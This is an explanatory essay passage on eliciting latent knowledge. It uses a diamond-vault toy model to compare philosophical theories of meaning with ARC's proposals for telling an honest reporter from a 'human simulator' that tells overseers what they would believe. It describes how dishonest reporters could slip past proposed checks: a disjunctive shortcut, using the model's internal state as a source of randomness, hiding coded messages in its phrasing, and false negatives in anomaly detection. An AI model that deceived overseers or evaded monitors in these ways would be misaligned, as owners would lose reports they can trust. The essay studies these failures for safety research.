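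Otherwise, Fodor asks only what depends on what at a given moment, not how the reporter came to work as it does. Teleosemantics instead looks at what a state was selected to do. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies this view to language models and argues that they have serious trouble meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, gives it internal states that represent which words tend to occur together. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model further, redirects those states towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their ratings of the model's answers.

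A reporter learns from human labels, so the argument seems to apply to it directly. An example from evolution helps to show why. The Stanford Encyclopedia imagines rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Did natural selection favour sensitivity to dogs, or to anything that looks like a dog? Millikan and Neander have answered that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes do not, so dogs explain why rabbits with these neurons survived. (Agar's rejoinder is that, by this reasoning, the neurons represent a certain kind of predator and not dogs as such.)

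In the vault example, the label has the same role as the hungry dog. Training keeps whatever matches the label, and the diamond matters only because it affects what the labeller believes. If the diamond were there but the label were "no", training would penalise a reporter that answered "yes". The reasoning that favours dogs over look-alikes therefore favours the labeller's belief over the diamond, so "yes" means something like "a person would believe that the diamond is there".

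Both reporters would have this content, since they have the same training record. When somebody forges the picture, a person would believe that the diamond is there, but the honest reporter answers "no". So on this theory, the honest reporter is the one that misrepresents.

Other philosophers think a model's training connects it more closely to the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that a model that handles only text can have meanings beyond those that people project onto it. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some training requires a model to match its outputs to the state of the world, and so may give it a function that involves the world. They think a model may even acquire such functions from a user's prompt.

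Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, disagrees. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, which evolution selected for success at activities such as feeding and fleeing. Language models were instead selected for producing adequate language. According to Cojocariu, this history connects them to the world only through the human raters' own connection to it.

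All the labels in the vault's training cases are true, so training rewards answers that match the world. The labels also all come from a person looking at a screen, so the reward always depends on what that person believes. To decide whether the reporter's function involves the fact or the belief, we would need cases in which the two differ, and the training set has none.

Fodor requires the dependence to hold at a single time, which rules out human belief as the content of the human simulator's "yes", despite the simulator's name. On his test, the "yes" is about either the picture or the diamond. Once training is over, nobody's belief has any part in producing the answer. If people became suspicious of all vault footage tomorrow, the simulator would still answer "yes" to the same pictures. Its answer depends on human beliefs only through its history, as the bell's effect on Pavlov's dog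 depended on earlier feedings.

Training preserved a link to *d* in the honest reporter and a link to the picture variable in the simulator, and someone who thinks history determines content could try to distinguish the reporters that way. But training preserved both links for the same reason, namely that they led to answers that matched the labels. Fodor's theory at least uses something that differs between the reporters, which is the variable their answers depend on now.

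*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without representing it. The training cases modestly support this, because in them a reporter whose answers were about human beliefs would get every question about the diamond right.

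## Can the test tell an honest mistake from a report of appearances?

So far we have assumed that the predictor is never wrong about the diamond. If it can be wrong, an honest reporter will sometimes tell the owner that a missing diamond is safe, and so will the human simulator. The owner would like to say that the honest reporter made a mistake, whereas the simulator only described how things looked.

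### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the agent's best guess. Suppose a question asks for the value of a variable Y, and the agent answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if, for every value y′ that Y could have,

Pr_A(Y = y given o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ given o).

Here o is everything the agent observes when it answers, and Pr_A is probability according to the agent's own model of the world, which may be inaccurate. An agent is honest if all its answers are honest.

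In the vault example, we can treat the predictor and the reporter as one agent and use the predictor's model. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.7 that the diamond is there, "yes" is honest and "no" is dishonest, wherever the diamond actually is. A probability of 0.51 would give the same result, because the definition doesn't account for how sure the agent is.

Oddly, this means that the honest answers to two questions can conflict. Suppose the predictor thinks there is a 40% chance that the diamond is in the vault, a 35% chance that it is in a robber's pack and a 25% chance that it is abroad. If the owner asks where the diamond is, the honest answer is "in the vault", but if the owner asks whether it is in the vault, the honest answer is "no". Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead ask an agent for its probabilities, which would require a different definition of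 honesty.

They illustrate honest mistakes with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report that a player is offside, the referee repeats the call, which is honest but not truthful. Nobody with the same information could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but believes they have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, the referee rules it offside. This call is also honest but not truthful, but the information was good and the referee's model of the world was wrong.

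### When honest answers are always true

Theorem 4.1 says that if an agent has good enough information and is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

The information is good enough if the agent is "in a position to correctly guess" Y. Whatever the agent observes, one value of Y must be the most likely according to the real probabilities, not the agent's, and that value must almost always be the true one. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is the same as requiring the true value to have a real probability of 1 given the observations.

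Capability is a matter of *regret*, the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The agent must keep its regret below some threshold across a wide range of distributions, not just in training. The proof then runs as follows:

1. By the result of Richens and Everitt, if an agent's regret is at most δ, the probabilities in its model differ from the real ones by at most a multiple of δ, say cδ.
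2. Given what the agent observes, the real probability of the true value is 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − cδ.
3. If cδ is less than 1/2, the agent gives the true value a probability of more than 1/2, so the true value is its best guess.
4. An honest answer is therefore true, and a true answer is honest.

If c were 20, for example, a regret below 0.025 would be enough. The theorem has the same technical restrictions as Theorem 5.1. It also implies only that capable agents' honest answers will be true, not that the agents will be honest.

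Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the agent can't always be right. If a video review catches every wrong call and the referee earns a reward for each right one, the first referee still does best by repeating what the linesmen say.

### A trick that fools the predictor

Christiano and colleagues mention that a person operating the vault might think of a trick that fools even the AI, and then the direct translator would also answer wrongly. To add such a trick to the toy model, let F mean that a thief has swapped the diamond for a perfect fake, so that the camera, the scales and everything else the predictor can use are as they would be with the real diamond. The predictor's diamond variable, *d*, is then on although the diamond is gone.

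Suppose that 2 of the 100 cases after the stronger AI takes over are like this:

| Cases | What has happened | *d* | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | the diamond is there | on | yes | yes |
| 28 | the diamond is visibly missing | off | no | no |
| 10 | the diamond is gone and the picture is forged (T) | off | no | **yes** |
| 2 | the diamond is gone and a perfect fake is there (F) | on | **yes** | **yes** |

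The honest reporter now says "yes" 62 times and is wrong twice. Theorem 4.1 does not apply, because the evidence is the same in all 62 cases but the diamond is there in only 60 of them (about 97%). The predictor is like the referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If the fake weighed slightly less than the diamond, and the predictor had wrongly learned to ignore the scales, it would be like the suspicious referee, and a more capable predictor would catch the thief.

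The simulator also says "yes" to the two perfect fakes. Those two answers are honest by the definition above, because they match the predictor's best guess. The definition compares an answer with what the agent believes, not with how the agent arrived at the answer. Of the simulator's 100 answers, 90 are honest, and it counts as dishonest only because of the ten forged pictures.

The two reporters now have very similar causal chains:

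- Human simulator: a diamond, or a trick that fools people → the picture on the screen → what a person would conclude → "yes"
- Honest reporter: a diamond, or a trick that fools the predictor → the predictor's evidence → *d* → "yes"

In both chains, two different causes produce the same evidence, which then produces the answer. The honest reporter therefore has its own disjunction problem, which is whether its "yes" means "the diamond is there" or "the diamond or a perfect fake is there".

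### Running the test on both reporters

When the predictor was never wrong, one version of Fodor's test distinguished the two reporters. If diamonds came to look different, the simulator would stop saying "yes" to them, but the honest reporter would not. Now that the predictor can be wrong, diamonds could change so much that it no longer recognised them, while perfect fakes of the old kind still fooled it. Diamonds would then stop causing the honest reporter's "yes", but the old kind of evidence still would. On this version of the test, the honest reporter's "yes" therefore means "the evidence is the kind that diamonds used to produce", which is a report of appearances, like the simulator's "the screen shows a diamond".

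Fodor's own comparison gives a different result. If the evidence from a real diamond no longer led to "yes", the evidence from a perfect fake wouldn't either, because it is the same evidence. If some flaw gave the fakes away, real diamonds would still lead to "yes". Fakes therefore depend on diamonds and not the reverse, so "yes" means that the diamond is there, and the honest reporter's two false answers are mistakes. But by the same reasoning, the simulator's 12 false answers are also mistakes about the diamond. (Changing the answering rule still leaves both reporters' answers without content.)

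By this test, therefore, either both reporters describe appearances or both make mistakes about the diamond. In the version where diamonds change, we can use the test to find out whose evidence each answer follows. But to conclude that one reporter is honest, we also have to assume that the predictor's evidence is what matters.

Adding a third observer shows this. An ordinary viewer is fooled in 12 of the 100 cases and the predictor in 2. Imagine an inspector who sees through 7 of the 10 forged pictures and so is fooled in 5 cases. A reporter that simulated the inspector would say "yes" 65 times, and its causal chain would look just like the others. Better observers make fewer mistakes, but the causal structure never changes along the series, so it can't separate reports of appearances from honest mistakes. The reporter that follows the predictor is the honest one because the owner asked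 what the predictor knows.

"Evidence" here has to include what an observer can do with the data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends all its camera and laser-scanner readings to a human who can't interpret the scanner's readings. The drone may therefore know much more than the human about the shapes of nearby objects, and a reporter that simulated the human would miss that knowledge.

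### The diamond or the predictor's belief

An honest "yes" could be about the diamond, or it could be about the predictor's belief that the diamond is there. The choice affects what we should say when something goes wrong:

| Case | Answer | If the answer is about the diamond | If it is about the predictor's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged picture, *d* off | "yes" | false and dishonest | false |
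| Perfect fake, *d* on | "yes" | false but honest | true |
| Perfect fake, *d* on | "no" | true but dishonest | false |

If the reporter's answers are about the predictor's belief, they can't be honest mistakes about the diamond. A reporter that correctly passes on *d* gives a true answer even when the diamond is gone. It can still be wrong about the predictor, for instance if a fault makes it misread *d*.

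Anyone who wants to distinguish dishonesty from error therefore needs answers to be about the world. In Friedl and colleagues' definitions, the answer is about the diamond, and its honesty depends on what the agent believes about the diamond. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly defines dishonesty as stating something the system believes is false, and incompetence as stating something false that the system believes is true. The distinction helps the owner locate the fault. If the owner loses a diamond because of an honest mistake, the predictor needs better sensors or more training, whereas a dishonest answer is the reporter's fault.

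But we can apply these definitions only if we already know what the answer means. If the simulator's "yes" means that the diamond is there, the simulator is dishonest in the ten forged cases, because *d* is off. If "yes" means that the screen shows a diamond, the answer is true and matches the predictor's variables, but it answers a different question from the one the owner asked. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by stipulating that each answer reports the value of the variable named in the question. The owner can do much the same by insisting on the ordinary English meaning of "yes".

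### Is the predictor's belief enough for safety?

An engineer might reply that the owner doesn't need to solve the distality problem. A reporter that passes on *d* gives the owner the predictor's belief, whether "yes" is strictly about the diamond or about *d*. In the 100 cases, such a reporter would cut the number of missing diamonds reported as safe from 12 to 2.

The two remaining losses still matter to the owner, and there could be more if the AI searched through many plans and found some that the predictor overrated. But preventing them requires a better predictor, so the engineer can treat them as a separate problem.

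More seriously, the reply assumes that *d* is a belief about the diamond. Diamonds and perfect fakes both turn *d* on, through the same evidence. So *d* may mean "the diamond is there", in which case it was wrong twice, or "something that gives diamond readings is there", in which case it was right all 62 times. If it means the second, a reporter that passes it on is not telling the owner what the predictor believes about the diamond.

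Correlation can't determine what *d* means. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares notions of representation in philosophy and several sciences, gives the example of a person wearing prisms, who may reach to the left for an object that is on the right. The misdirected reach reveals an error that measuring the information in the person's internal state would not, because that state carries as much information about what they see as it would without the prisms.

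The prisms suggest looking at how a system uses its internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein do this for language models in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They look for something inside a model that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. To count as belief-like, it should do well on their four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They reject the argument that a model trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in at least some areas because doing so was useful. A predictor trained only to forecast camera footage could keep track of the diamond for the same reason.

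### What the ELK report counts as knowledge

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs that a model gave one answer while knowing that another was better. Applied to a reporter that says "yes" when the picture is forged, the signs are:

1. The question is clearly about something in the world, here whether the diamond is there.
2. "Yes" and "no" are very different answers.
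3. The diamond has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
4. The AI understands how people talk about diamonds, and would answer correctly in cases that people can judge.
5. The best forecast depends on whether the diamond is there.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with the diamond's presence, and this correlation lowers the AI's loss, the penalty for bad forecasts.
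7. Because of that same feature, the AI's forecast in this case does much better with the diamond gone than it would have done with the diamond there.

Suppose that a week later any forgery has ended, and a jeweller examines whatever is on the pedestal in front of the camera. A predictor that relied on the current picture would forecast that the jeweller finds a real diamond in 72 cases, and would be wrong in 12 of them. One that used *d* would forecast this in 62 cases and be wrong in 2. The correlation between *d* and the diamond prevents ten wrong forecasts, which are exactly the cases with forged pictures, in which the AI knew that the diamond was gone.

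The jeweller's examination also gives us a reason to say that *d* is about the diamond. When a perfect fake turns *d* on, the predictor forecasts that the stone will pass the examination, and it doesn't. The failed forecast shows that something has gone wrong, just as a missed reach does for the person wearing prisms. If *d* meant only "something that gives diamond readings is there", it would not have justified such a confident forecast.

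But suppose nobody ever examines the stones, and perfect fakes never affect anything the predictor has to forecast. Then *d* matches the diamond in 98 of the 100 cases and "the diamond or a perfect fake" in all 100, and both readings explain the predictor's low loss equally well. The signs still support the conclusion that the predictor didn't know about the fakes, since its forecasts would have been just as accurate with real diamonds. But we can't tell from those signs which of the two things it believed.

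The sixth sign also has a problem if the predictor is always wrong. If every stone in the vault has always been a fake, *d* has never been correlated with a diamond. But the predictor might have learned about diamonds elsewhere and forecast that the stone will scratch glass, which seems to show a false belief that it is a diamond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument by Mendelovici. Someone who represents objects as intrinsically heavy, although nothing is, might infer that an object that is hard to lift on Earth would also be hard to lift on the Moon. To explain this reasonable but mistaken inference, a theory of content has to allow representations that are wrong every time. Christiano and colleagues can accept such cases, because they don't claim that their signs are necessary for knowledge. They say that the final decision rests on human judgement.

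They themselves favour the ordinary cause over its imitations. They imagine people who think miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party in the usual way, the AI should say miasma was present, since something real lies behind the pattern that people call miasma. If a terrorist poisoned the guests and produced the same pattern, the AI should not say this. They add that the concept of miasma is too vague for this to be a fair test of a training method.

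They also observe that a tampered scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. This resembles Fodor's asymmetry. A forger copies the look of diamonds, so if diamonds had always looked different, the fakes would have too, whereas diamonds would look the same if nobody had ever forged one. That would support saying that *d* is about diamonds. But forged pictures copy diamonds as well, so it would equally support saying that the simulator's "yes" is about diamonds. This asymmetry also depends on how the fakes came about, while Fodor requires the dependence to hold at a single time. If diamonds began to look different today, a fake already on the pedestal would still turn *d* on.

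## Can dependence be checked inside a model?

Fodor could only imagine a world in which cows no longer cause "cow", but an engineer can change a value inside the vault's AI and see whether the reporter's answer changes. Researchers at ARC and elsewhere have proposed several checks on how a reporter arrives at its answers. They did not present these checks as versions of Fodor's test, so the comparison is an interpretation.

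In the toy model, the honest reporter reads the predictor's diamond variable, *d*, and the human simulator reads its picture variable, *v*. Call the tampering variable *t*, and suppose the predictor switches *v* on when either *d* or *t* is on. In an ordinary training case, with a diamond and no tampering, both answer "yes". The engineer then changes some of the values:

| What the engineer does | *d* | *t* | *v* | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
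|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | on | off | on | yes | yes |
| switches *d* off and leaves *v* alone | off | off | on | no | **yes** |
| switches *v* off and leaves *d* alone | on | off | off | yes | **no** |
| switches *d* off and lets the predictor recompute *v* | off | off | off | no | no |
| switches *d* off and *t* on, and lets the predictor recompute *v* | off | on | on | no | **yes** |

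The reporters now give different answers in a training case, without anyone having to stage a theft that fools people. Holding *d* off also comes close to what Fodor's test requires, because it breaks the link from diamonds to *d*. If the predictor then recomputes *v*, diamonds no longer make the simulator answer "yes", but tampering still does. The same thing happened when we supposed that diamonds looked different.

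This check works only if you know which value is *d* and which is *v*. An engineer who mixed them up would switch off *v*, see the simulator's answer change to "no", and conclude that the simulator was honest. The values in a real network have no labels, so researchers have looked for other signs of honesty.

### Penalising reporters that read late variables

One possible sign of a dishonest reporter is that it relies on values the predictor computes late. The predictor computes what happens in the room before it computes what the camera will show, so the forecast video is the most "downstream" part of its computation. Christiano and colleagues find it suspicious if a reporter needs the video, since an honest one could answer as soon as the predictor had located the diamond.

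They therefore considered penalizing the reporter during training for all the computation that went into the predictor values it selects to read. A reporter could avoid this penalty by reading only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work, so the penalty also covers the reporter's own computation.

Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The honest reporter can answer "no" once the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to wait for the rest of the video to determine whether a viewer would notice.

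But Christiano and colleagues found a third reporter that defeats the penalty. It answers "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be in the room *or* that the human will believe it is. They imagine a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber has rigged the camera, the human is certain to believe the diamond is safe, so the third reporter answers "yes" even though the diamond may still disappear.

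Suppose the predictor works in ten stages. Stage 3 determines whether there is tampering, stage 8 determines where the diamond is, and stage 10 determines what the picture shows. Suppose also that in 20 of 1,000 training cases, someone tampers with the camera undetectably but leaves the diamond alone. The labeller sees a diamond and correctly writes "yes", so all three reporters match every label.

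| Reporter | Average stage at which it answers in training | Answer when the picture is forged and the diamond is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 8 | no |
| Human simulator | 10 | yes |
| "Diamond or human belief" reporter | 7.9 | yes |

The penalty rules out the human simulator but favours the third reporter over the honest one. The third reporter saves little here because its shortcut helps in only 20 cases. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the predictor is so large that each further value takes a great deal of computation, even a small chance of stopping early can justify a long search for a shortcut.

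### Fodor's test on a disjunctive reporter

Philosophers gave "cow or horse on a dark night" as an example of a meaning that a good theory should exclude. The third reporter follows a disjunctive rule of this kind. In the toy model, a viewer believes the diamond is there whenever *d* or *t* is on, so the reporter answers "yes" whenever either is on. It gives the same answers as the human simulator in all four possible situations, but it doesn't need the picture.

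Fodor's test runs as follows:

1. Suppose that diamonds stopped causing "yes" because an engineer deleted the part of the rule that reads *d*. Tampering would still cause "yes" through *t*.
2. Suppose instead that the engineer deleted the part that reads *t*. Diamonds would still cause "yes" through *d*.
3. Neither law depends on the other, so "yes" means neither "the diamond is there" nor "there is undetectable tampering".
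4. Deleting the part that reads *t* also breaks the law that diamonds or tampering cause "yes", yet diamonds go on causing it. The diamond law therefore doesn't depend on the disjunctive law, and "yes" doesn't mean the disjunction either.

Fodor's four conditions, taken strictly, give this reporter's "yes" no content. If we add the rule that a symbol means "A or B" when neither cause's link to the symbol depends asymmetrically on the other's, "yes" means "diamond or undetectable tampering". It is then true even when the diamond is gone and the picture is faked.

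Either way, the test distinguishes this reporter from the honest reporter, although on Fodor's own comparison it failed to distinguish the human simulator from the honest one. A forged picture affects the simulator only by passing for a picture of a real diamond, whereas the disjunctive reporter responds to tampering directly, so the tampering doesn't have to look like anything else. But training wouldn't produce a rule with two labelled parts, so an engineer would have to find them before deleting one.

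### Sensitivity to the predictor's state

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* sorted them by the counterexamples that defeat them. Several entrants started from two situations with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. Since only the honest reporter answers differently in the two, they suggested rewarding a reporter if its answers change with the predictor's latent state.

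A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the latent state as a source of randomness. Suppose a person watching a video would be 95% sure that the diamond is there. The reporter scrambles the latent state into a number from 1 to 100 and answers "no" if the number is above 95. When the person would be certain, as in training, the reporter always gives the person's answer. Its answers depend on the predictor's state, but not on what that state implies about the diamond.

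Other entrants wanted to reward only useful information, for example by training a second AI to guess the predictor's internal values from the reporter's answers. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that no human can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The second AI would then learn a great deal about the predictor without the owner learning anything about the diamond.

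### Changing one answer and checking the others

Demski's proposal in *ELK Thought Dump* comes closer to Fodor's test. A reporter should be able to answer questions and also to alter the predictor so that it reasons as if some answer were different. Applied to the vault, the check has these steps:

1. Take a case in which the reporter says that the diamond is there.
2. Make the smallest change to the latent state that turns this answer into "no".
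3. Recompute everything that the predictor derives from the changed values.
4. Ask further questions, such as what the camera shows and what the scales under the diamond read.
5. Have a human judge whether the answers make sense together.

With an honest reporter, the smallest change might switch *d* off, and the predictor would then forecast an empty pedestal and a lower weight. Demski withholds from the reporter which change was made, so the reporter must answer each question by examining the predictor and can't imitate a person who knows that the diamond is supposed to be missing.

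The Alignment Research Center raised two difficulties. First, the predictor may have no fixed place for facts about the diamond. It might store a list of statements in an internal language, in an order that depends on what it happened to detect first, which would make it unclear what counts as a small change. Second, the reporter might treat one part of the latent state as a notepad. The smallest change that produces the answer "no" would then be to write "suppose the diamond is gone" on the notepad. The reporter would read the note and answer every question the way a person would if they imagined the diamond was gone, so all its answers would be consistent with each other.

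Demski had described the same trick and noticed that the bad reporter reads its instructions from the same place whatever the question, whereas an honest one would read from different places for different facts. Demski asked whether this difference could be used to repair the proposal, but did not work out how.

A simpler idea is to look for a part of the predictor in which changing one value has the same effects as changing the corresponding thing in the vault. Demski rejects this because predictors also infer causes from effects. If a predictor infers a burglary from broken glass, the value for the glass causes the value for the burglary, although in the world the burglary broke the glass. The causal order inside the predictor is therefore an unreliable guide to which value stands for which event. This is also a problem for a penalty on downstream variables.

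### Reasons for consistency

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about a different approach, which they admitted was vague. People expect certain patterns in a reporter's answers. For example, if the diamond is in the room at 10 minutes, it will probably still be there at 11 minutes. Both reporters' answers fit this pattern, but for different reasons. The honest reporter's answers fit because the predictor has some structure that links the two facts, perhaps two artificial neurons with a strong connection between them. The simulator's answers fit because it looks for a story about the video that would make sense to a human.

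Sometimes the difference shows up in the answers themselves. Christiano and colleagues describe a plan with a harmless-looking feature X, such as reading one location in memory over and over. The predictor knows that X leads to tampering 49% of the time, but people think it does so only 1% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, so given X, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The two reporters' answers over many such cases are:

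| Given X, how often the reporter says that | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| there was tampering | 49% | 25% |
| the diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| both are true | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as equally good explanations of a safe-looking diamond, and once it has reported one, it rarely reports the other. If the two reports were independent, it would give both in about 6% of cases. The honest reporter's two reports are independent, since it gives both in about 0.5% of cases, which is roughly 1% of 49%. Training could penalise the simulator for so rarely giving both, but a more elaborate simulator could learn to adjust its answers and hide the pattern.

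Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to judge both the consistency and the reason for it. Training might favour simple reasons, or reasons that depend on facts about the predictor rather than the reporter. They also suggested asking how much more likely the reason would be if the reporter were correctly matching the predictor's picture of the world to the human's. Fodor's theory likewise depends on why horses cause "cow", not just on the fact that they do.

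### Is this "yes" produced for the usual reason?

Over the following year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned almost entirely to this approach. Paul Christiano set out the new version in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The first step is to explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in training cases where the diamond appears because it is really there. The next is to check whether the same explanation applies in a new case where the forecast shows a diamond. If it doesn't, the case is an anomaly, even if the video looks normal.

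Suppose the usual explanation for an unchanged picture of a diamond is that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Christiano thinks even an atom-for-atom replica would be an anomaly, because atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances fail to dislodge them, and the swap was a huge disturbance that happened to leave identical atoms behind.

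The method can only detect what the predictor has inferred. If a thief's fake fools the predictor too, the predictor produces its forecast in the usual way and there is no anomaly to find.

Christiano, like Fodor, looks at how things work now, not how they came about. The finished network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, should be enough to explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond, though one could also explain it by saying that training rewarded accurate forecasts.

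A real explanation will have many parts, and nobody will know in advance which are the bad ones. Suppose that according to the predictor, 97% of safe-looking diamonds in training are safe because nobody tried to steal them, 2.9% are safe because a guard stopped the thief, and 0.1% only look safe because of tampering. The owner is confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.2%. Any set of parts that covers at least 99.8% of the cases could then be the complete set of good reasons. The method flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it. Without tampering, the remaining parts still cover 99.9% of the cases, so the method flags a tampered case. Without the guard, they cover only 97.1%, which is too few, so the method doesn't flag a case explained by the guard.

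Christiano acknowledges that false alarms are a serious problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, a new defence is as unusual as tampering, and the method flags both. He sees no solution when there is only one sensor, because "the normal reason the camera shows a diamond" doesn't single out one link in the chain from the diamond to the camera. This is the distality problem again, although Christiano doesn't use the term.

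As a remedy, Christiano suggests adding a pressure plate under the diamond and looking for the point where the causes of the camera's and the plate's readings meet. A new defence affects both readings by keeping the diamond where it is. A robber who tampers with the camera and the plate affects each separately, so the diamond no longer explains why they agree. This would rule out the picture as what the AI is tracking, since the picture doesn't press on the plate, but it wouldn't rule out "diamond or perfect fake", because a good enough fake would look right and weigh the right amount.

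Engineers have begun to build detectors of this general kind, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found none effective across all the models and tasks it tested.

### Primes and impostors

Anomaly detection assumes that if two mechanisms are different, some reasonably fast procedure can tell them apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* tests this assumption with an example from number theory.

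The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime. You pick a smaller number *a*, raise it to the power *n*, and divide the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for most choices of *a*. But a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*.

The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat test because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime passes for a simpler reason, since its only prime factor is itself. Passing the test corresponds to a diamond appearing on camera, primes to real diamonds, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Someone who had only the Fermat test would have a disjunction problem, because "passes" fits "prime or Carmichael number" better than it fits "prime".

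Better tests can show that 561 isn't prime. Dividing 2<sup>280</sup> by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2<sup>140</sup> by 561 leaves 67, so 67 squared also leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560. But mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before they found efficient tests like this in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to turn the old test into a better one automatically. Training might likewise find a predictor that forecasts tampered footage correctly without finding any procedure that distinguishes tampering from the real thing.

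The author knew of no pair of clearly different mechanisms that nobody could distinguish efficiently. Even so, the author put the chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable, in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering, at only about 20%. If they aren't, rewarding honesty won't help, because training can't find an honest reporter to reward. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* adds that even perfect labels for every situation would then be useless. In such a case, the predictor in a sense doesn't "know" about the tampering at all.

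### Criticism from a former researcher

The Alignment Research Center has drawn attention to a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who used to work there. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the attackers down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this rescue and still exclude tampering. Colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases like this one, but Matolcsi suspected that a robber with an unfamiliar drill might also trigger one. They could not settle the disagreement because nobody had a working algorithm or even a clear idea of what one would look like.

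ARC's answer to the nanobots relies on tampering being fragile. If we delete half of the steps in an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If we do the same to a plan to fake the footage, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. A plan is suspicious if carrying out only part of it would produce contradictory footage.

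Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but sees several problems. A plan with 30 steps has over a billion subsets, although a good search might not need to try them all. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and half of a plan to hire people might produce no contradiction. The method can also wrongly flag an honest AI. If a robber is trying to fake the footage and the AI defends every camera, deleting half of the AI's plan leaves half of the cameras faked.

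*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by a current researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out that Matolcsi's criticisms came before much of what is now central to ARC's work. But it lists anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and concedes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC still wants to explain how networks produce their behaviour and to use the explanations to detect misalignment. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director made this the priority for six months.

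The same account gives a reason not to rely on the finished network alone. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could find *d* by studying them. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record new structure as it forms. The training history would be evidence about how the network works, but it would not be part of what gives the network's answers their meaning.

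### Which variable is the diamond?

Under most of these proposals, an engineer can break the right link only if they already know which internal variable stands for the diamond and which stands for the screen. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this problem with a neuron that stands for a person in front of a camera. Researchers could check that a person appears on camera when the neuron is on, and that the neuron comes on when they would expect a person to be there. Finding the neuron is harder than completing the rest of the explanation.

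In the vault's training cases, however, *d* and *v* would both pass those two checks, because each is on exactly when there is a diamond and each makes the forecast show one. Christiano and colleagues had similarly worried about finding a neuron that means "a human thinks there is a diamond", and suggested examining its relations to other neurons.

Checking for dependence helps a little in the toy model. Switching *d* on switches *v* on when the predictor recomputes it, but switching *v* on doesn't change *d*, so *v* depends asymmetrically on *d* inside the predictor. *v* depends on *t* in the same way, though, so we can't tell from the asymmetry alone whether *d* or *t* is the diamond. The direction may also be reversed if the predictor reasons backwards from a picture to its cause.

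### Any algorithm in any network

Causal abstraction is a more general method for matching a neural network's internal values to meaningful variables. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, such as "work out whether the diamond is there, then answer". They run the network on two inputs, copy the values that supposedly represent the diamond from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

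A network may spread one fact over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's values as a new set of variables. They change one of the new variables and then convert everything back. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which roughly means they look for each fact along fixed directions in the layer's values.

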